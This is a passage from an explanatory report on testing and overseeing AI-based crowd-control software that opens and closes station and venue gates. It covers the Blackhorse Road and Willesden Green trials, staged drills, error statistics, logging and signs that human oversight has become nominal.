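Relying on a crowd manager to intercept the command is a weaker safeguard. Safety analysts in the process industries commonly assume that a trained operator responding to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, and only if the operator has enough time to respond. Even that reduction is hard to assume when the crowd manager has one minute to respond over a busy radio channel.

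The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI beyond advice against AI-based fault correction at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI in more detail. It separates AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes AI that performs the safety function itself from AI that only affects it indirectly. A simple limiter around a neural network fits this approach well because engineers can assess the limiter without having to explain the network.

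The report contains no requirements, however. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide them. An operator cannot learn from either document what to do when the concourse and the forecourt are both filling up and every gate setting endangers somebody.

### Filling the gaps by contract

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a crowd manager to decide, or a minimum number of stewards who must stand outside a gate before software may close it. Operators can add some of these missing requirements to the purchase contract. The contract can also require every ability listed in Article 14(4), whether or not the system is high-risk, and specify the safe state of each device. It can require the vendor to announce software updates before an event and hand over the logs after an accident.

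The duties in Article 26 belong in the venue's own safety plan, because no vendor can give a crowd manager authority over the venue. The plan should name the overseer for each event, the training that person has completed and the staff who must be in place.

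## Testing the system and its operators before and during live use

Only a test can show whether the trained overseer named in an event's safety plan would catch a wrong closure in time. Few operators have published such tests. The most detailed public account of software that moved real station gates comes from Blackhorse Road, a London Underground station, in autumn 2019.

### A trial in which staff approved nothing

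The University of Portsmouth and Cubic Transportation Systems developed the system with Transport for London and a train company. Nine overhead sensors counted passengers, and the software calculated how many of the seven gates should face each way. According to the University of Portsmouth's *WP10 Dissemination Plan*, which includes a draft paper on the trial, the team first tested the software in a laboratory on recorded sensor data. At the station, two gates kept a fixed direction, four changed direction only if staff approved, and one changed automatically.

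During one morning peak, the software made 366 calculations and requested a change in 106 of them. Staff approved none of the requests, and the only gate that changed was the automatic one. The draft describes one calculation a minute for three hours, which would make 180, so one of these figures must be wrong. Every minute from 8:00 to 8:16, the software requested a fifth entry gate.

The system could also close entry gates when the area at the top of an escalator became too full. That area passed its thresholds about ten times in two weeks, and several times nobody acted on the system's request. At least once, gates in automatic mode closed, the crowd dispersed and the gates reopened. Staff seemed to find the requests distracting, and 66 per cent said they would be happy with a fully automatic gateline.

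The draft predicts that staff will switch more gates to automatic as their confidence grows. But when staff ignore a request, that doesn't show the request was right, and the measured benefits were small. Average peak throughput rose by 0.016 per cent for entry and 3.1 per cent for exit. The draft's much larger figure, a 76 per cent cut in waiting time at the gates, comes from a model in which five of the seven gates were automatic. The draft also reports that 43 per cent more people entered in minutes with a request than in minutes without one, but surges of people trigger the requests. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* reports that the trial led to no further rollout and suggests the pandemic as a reason.

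### From replay to wider powers

A safer approach is to give the software more authority only when measurements justify it, and to decide in advance what would be grounds for withdrawing it. The numbers in this table are starting points rather than standards.

| Stage | What to measure | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Dangerous moments missed; harmful recommendations | The software flags every known dangerous moment early enough to act | It makes a harmful recommendation: correct it and replay every event |
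| Shadow running | Missed detections, false alarms, forecast errors in the busiest minutes, outages | Ten events pass without a harmful recommendation, including a full house, heavy rain and a cancelled train | It makes a harmful recommendation, or an outage goes unnoticed |
| Advice only | Good advice followed, bad advice rejected, time from alert to decision | Staff catch the planted errors in drills and decide in time | Staff ignore most advice or follow it without checking |
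| Approve-first, for the entry rate at one gate | Requests approved, rejected and unanswered; time from alert to gate movement; time to regain manual control | Staff answer every request at ten events, and the gate makes no unsafe movement | The gate moves without approval, an interlock has to block a command, or requests go unanswered |
| Wider powers, one action at a time | The same, plus density wherever people wait | A yearly review confirms each power | Any of these failures occurs: withdraw that power and any other that uses the same data |

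A replay needs the counts from each entrance, the train times and a record of what staff did. Arrival patterns can differ a lot within one site. At a 2026 World Cup stadium, nearly one in five people who used a pedestrian bridge crossed it in the last hour before kick-off, compared with one in ten at the rail area, according to NYU's *What the World Cup Taught Us About Crowd Movement*. A replay based on the site's average would make the bridge look quieter in that hour than it was. A replay cannot show what would have happened if staff had followed a recommendation that differed from what they did.

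In shadow running, the crowd manager should not see the software's output. Otherwise they may act on it before anyone has shown that it is sound. The French camera trial included a short version of this stage, in which the software analysed live video but nobody used its alerts. The national railway told Dumont and de La Gontrie that this work should take several days or even weeks, so that it covers a range of crowd sizes, light and weather.

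The system should first control a device whose mistakes staff can easily reverse. In the example station, that could be a single gate whose entry rate varies between 120 and 200 people a minute. Blackhorse Road suggests stopping at this stage if staff leave requests unanswered. The operator then has to find out whether the requests are unnecessary, too frequent or going to the wrong person. Making the gate automatic would end the requests without showing why staff left them unanswered.

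Some teams have used complete systems at real sites. *Recent Developments in Crowd Management* (Nishinari, Feliciani and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that combines live observation, simulation and crowd control, which the team operated with security and facility managers. But published trials that measure each stage before moving to the next are very hard to find.

### Measuring missed detections

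The software's own records cannot show what it missed, so somebody has to find out independently, which the French trial hardly attempted.

The most direct way to test a crowding alert is to stage a scene with volunteers, and the operator can lower the alert threshold so that nobody has to be packed in tightly. Suppose volunteers walk one by one into a marked square of 25 m², up to 50 people, or 2 per m². With the threshold set to 1.5 people per m², the alert should come when the 38th person enters. If it comes only at the 45th, the software is missing about one person in six. The test cannot show whether the count would still be right at 5 per m², when people block the camera's view of each other.

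TfL staged many scenes at Willesden Green station, where software monitored the existing cameras from October 2022 to September 2023. The software could only raise alerts or collect data. TfL's *Smart Stations* describes a colleague falling on the stairs and a police firearms officer carrying a machete and a handgun through the closed station. The trial did not test alerts for dangerous crowding because the software only counted people entering and leaving.

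The Willesden Green team also used staged scenes to train the software. Scenes used for training make poor tests, so an operator should reserve some scenes for testing and film them with different people, clothes and lighting. The operator should also label staged alerts in the log. TfL included them in its totals, which makes some kinds of incident look more common than they were.

Hand-labelled footage shows how well the software detects overcrowding among real visitors. Two people who cannot see the alerts should separately mark every minute in which an area was too full, then compare their marks with the software's. They need to watch randomly chosen minutes as well as busy ones, because footage from around the alerts contains few misses. If they find 40 overcrowded minutes and the software flagged 36 of them, it missed 10 per cent. But if all 40 come from one evening and one camera,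 they are little more than a single test. Footage also cannot show a crowd that no camera covered.

Simulation can supply the dangerous crowds that most venues' footage lacks. Boendermaker searched simulated conditions in Breda for those that produced the worst crowding. Problems were likely when many visitors arrived from particular directions and people wanted a lot of personal space. An operator could use a similar search to find situations where a controller reacts too late. However, feeding simulated counts into the controller bypasses the cameras, so it does not test whether they would detect the crowd. The simulation will also omit anything its designers did not think of.

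### Drills in which the system is wrong, silent or frozen

Crowd managers need a place to practise where a wrong decision cannot hurt anyone. EUROCONTROL's *SHADOW* describes a real-time simulator that copies the live platform for managing Europe's air traffic network and lets people take part in validation exercises. A venue could do something similar on a smaller scale by playing a recorded event through a copy of its control-room screens.

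Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it when it is right. Each needs its own exercise:

- **The system is wrong.** It recommends 160 people a minute when the forecourt has room and the concourse needs 120, or proposes to close a gate although a steward has reported a packed forecourt. The trainer records the share of bad recommendations that staff catch.
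- **The system is silent.** The concourse fills up on the live pictures, but no alert comes. The trainer records how long it takes before somebody notices.
- **The system is frozen.** The count stays at 800 while people keep arriving. The trainer records when staff distrust the number and when they have manual control of the gates.

The exercises must also include plenty of sound recommendations, because a manager who rejects everything will catch every error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal-detection task, in which results depend both on how well people tell good from bad and on how readily they object. Drill results therefore need to include both the share of bad recommendations rejected and the share of good ones accepted. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for tests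 of both abilities in every high-risk application.

#### What 20 out of 20 proves

Suppose the staff catch all of 20 planted errors. If they miss a share *p* of such errors in the long run, and each error is an independent test, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

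*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If staff catch all 20 errors in a test, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such errors, at the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. If they miss one of the 20, the bound rises to about 22 per cent. To bring it below 5 per cent, they would have to catch 59 errors in a row.

The same formula applies to the software. If a stadium runs 30 large events in a year without a dangerous command, the true rate of such commands could still be almost one event in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in 50 would take 149 events without a dangerous command, or about five years. Live experience therefore cannot replace the fixed limits built into the gates.

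Judging one person's performance can take hundreds of tests. Many airports insert images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one airport. About 100 tests per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers, but decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed between 159 and 324, depending on the period. A crowd manager who works ten events a year will not face that many planted errors, so drills are better for judging the whole arrangement than for ranking its staff.

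Screeners who did well with the inserted images were also more likely to find real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they found a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent) than of the images, some of which probably looked artificial. Drill scores are also likely to overstate how well crowd managers would do at a real event, because people in a drill know that something will go wrong. An unannounced exercise would be more realistic, but errors should not be planted in a system that controls gates during an event. Unlike missing a fake bomb, approving a fake closure could cause harm, because it may shut a real gate.

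#### Timing the whole response

In the example concourse, the gates have to close within five minutes of the alert, because people already past them take another minute to arrive. The trainer should time each step until the gate has actually moved, and look at the slowest results. If nine closures take four minutes each and one takes nine, the average of four and a half minutes is within the limit, but the nine-minute closure would still put the crowd in danger.

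The time to regain manual control, including any time spent finding the key, runs from the decision to take over until a steward can move the gate and the software no longer can. If the gates keep admitting 200 people a minute while 120 leave, the concourse gains 240 people during a three-minute search for the key, or 0.6 per m².

Drills should also include the staff who use the system least. At Willesden Green, supervisors who rarely worked at the station forgot their login details and how to use the software. Drills also need repeating, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their earlier habits.

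### Checks on the day

A system that has passed every test can still fail later if, for example, somebody hangs a banner in front of a camera. Before the doors open, the system operator should compare each camera's view with a reference picture and ask a steward to walk through its detection area to check that the count rises by one. The operator should also compare the floor plan with the actual barriers and kiosks, and check the thresholds against a signed list, because it is easy to forget to reset a threshold that somebody lowered for a test or raised to stop false alarms.

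The failures at Willesden Green show why operators need to monitor more than whether a system is online. One of two graphics processors stopped working, and the team found out only when expected alerts failed to appear. The system was also offline for several days because its mobile data allowance had run out. Another fault sent about 4 million video frames to the computer in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000, and processing stopped. TfL then introduced reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames per second the software was processing.

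Work on other equipment can also disrupt the crowd system. A fire-panel test at the station cut the power, and a network switch returned to its original settings. The design included a backup power supply that should have prevented this, but it was missing. The crowd system therefore needs another check after any electrical, network or fire-alarm work.

### Logs and near misses

The log must let a reviewer reconstruct what the crowd manager knew at the time. For each request, it should contain the full alert as shown on screen, the limits in force and any muted cameras. It should also record when the request appeared, when somebody opened it, who decided and why, and when the gate actually moved.

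The published sample from Blackhorse Road lists passenger counts, gate directions and requests for each minute. It shows that the software sent repeated requests for the same gate, but not whether staff had considered and rejected them or had never looked at them. A button marked "not needed" would have distinguished the two cases. Supervisors at Willesden Green had three useful choices: correct and needing action, correct but needing none, or incorrect.

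Some supervisors there responded hours or days later, which raised the average response time. The team configured the system to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour, which lowered the average without making anyone respond sooner. A log should mark such alerts as expired so that nobody later thinks a person read them.

A near miss is an event in which nobody was hurt but one more failure could have caused harm. The operator should review every case where crowd density came within 10 per cent of its limit, a decision missed its deadline, an interlock blocked a command, or a steward contradicted the software and was right. The review should happen within a few days and include the stewards, who may remember something the data did not record, such as a blocked staircase. It should end with a change to a threshold, a camera, a procedure or the number of staff, or with a written reason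 for changing nothing.

People will report their own mistakes only if it is safe to do so. TfL agreed from the start not to use the Willesden Green system in disciplinary procedures or to measure staff performance. An organisation that makes the same promise gives up an easy way to identify weak performers, but it loses little if it runs too few drills to identify them reliably.

### Approving the system again after an update

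An update can make earlier test results unreliable. At Willesden Green, the team watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed, then retrained it on those cases. The number of alerts rose enormously. When the software kept flagging parents who walked through the gates with their children, the team set it to ignore people shorter than the gate. That was sensible for detecting fare evasion, but a similar filter in a crowd counter would miss many of the people in a concourse full of families.

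After each update, the operator should retest the system on the recorded events and staged scenes that the vendor has never used for training. The system should then return to shadow running for at least one busy event before it controls devices again. After adding a camera, moving a barrier or changing a threshold, the operator should repeat at least the tests whose results the change could affect. Nobody should install an update during an event, and the operator needs a way to restore the previous version. Software that keeps learning during use changes without an announced update, so the operator should switch off learning whenever the software can move a device.

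### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Oversight can weaken even if the system passes all its tests. The best-known sign is that staff approve nearly every request, but this is ambiguous because most of a good system's requests should be approved. If staff approve 199 of 200 requests during events and catch nearly all planted errors in drills, the system may simply be right, but if they approve the planted errors too, they have stopped checking.

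Approvals that come faster than anyone can read the evidence are harder to excuse. Suppose a drill shows that people need at least 15 seconds to check the picture, the trend and the waiting area. If half the approvals at a real event take three seconds, operators are approving those requests without checking all the evidence. Approving a full closure before the steward has reported is a similar warning sign.

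The third sign is what happens to people who overrule the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories. Advisers were allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but they were rewarded for meeting targets for the number issued, and many notices went out without a proper review. At a station, the equivalent would be a crowd manager who slows the gates after a match and then has to explain the delay to the commercial director.

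EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. For a crowd system, this means asking whether each action would be acceptable if nobody checked it. If an unchecked full closure would be unacceptable, the venue should disable the software's ability to carry one out until staff have shown in new drills that they are checking again.
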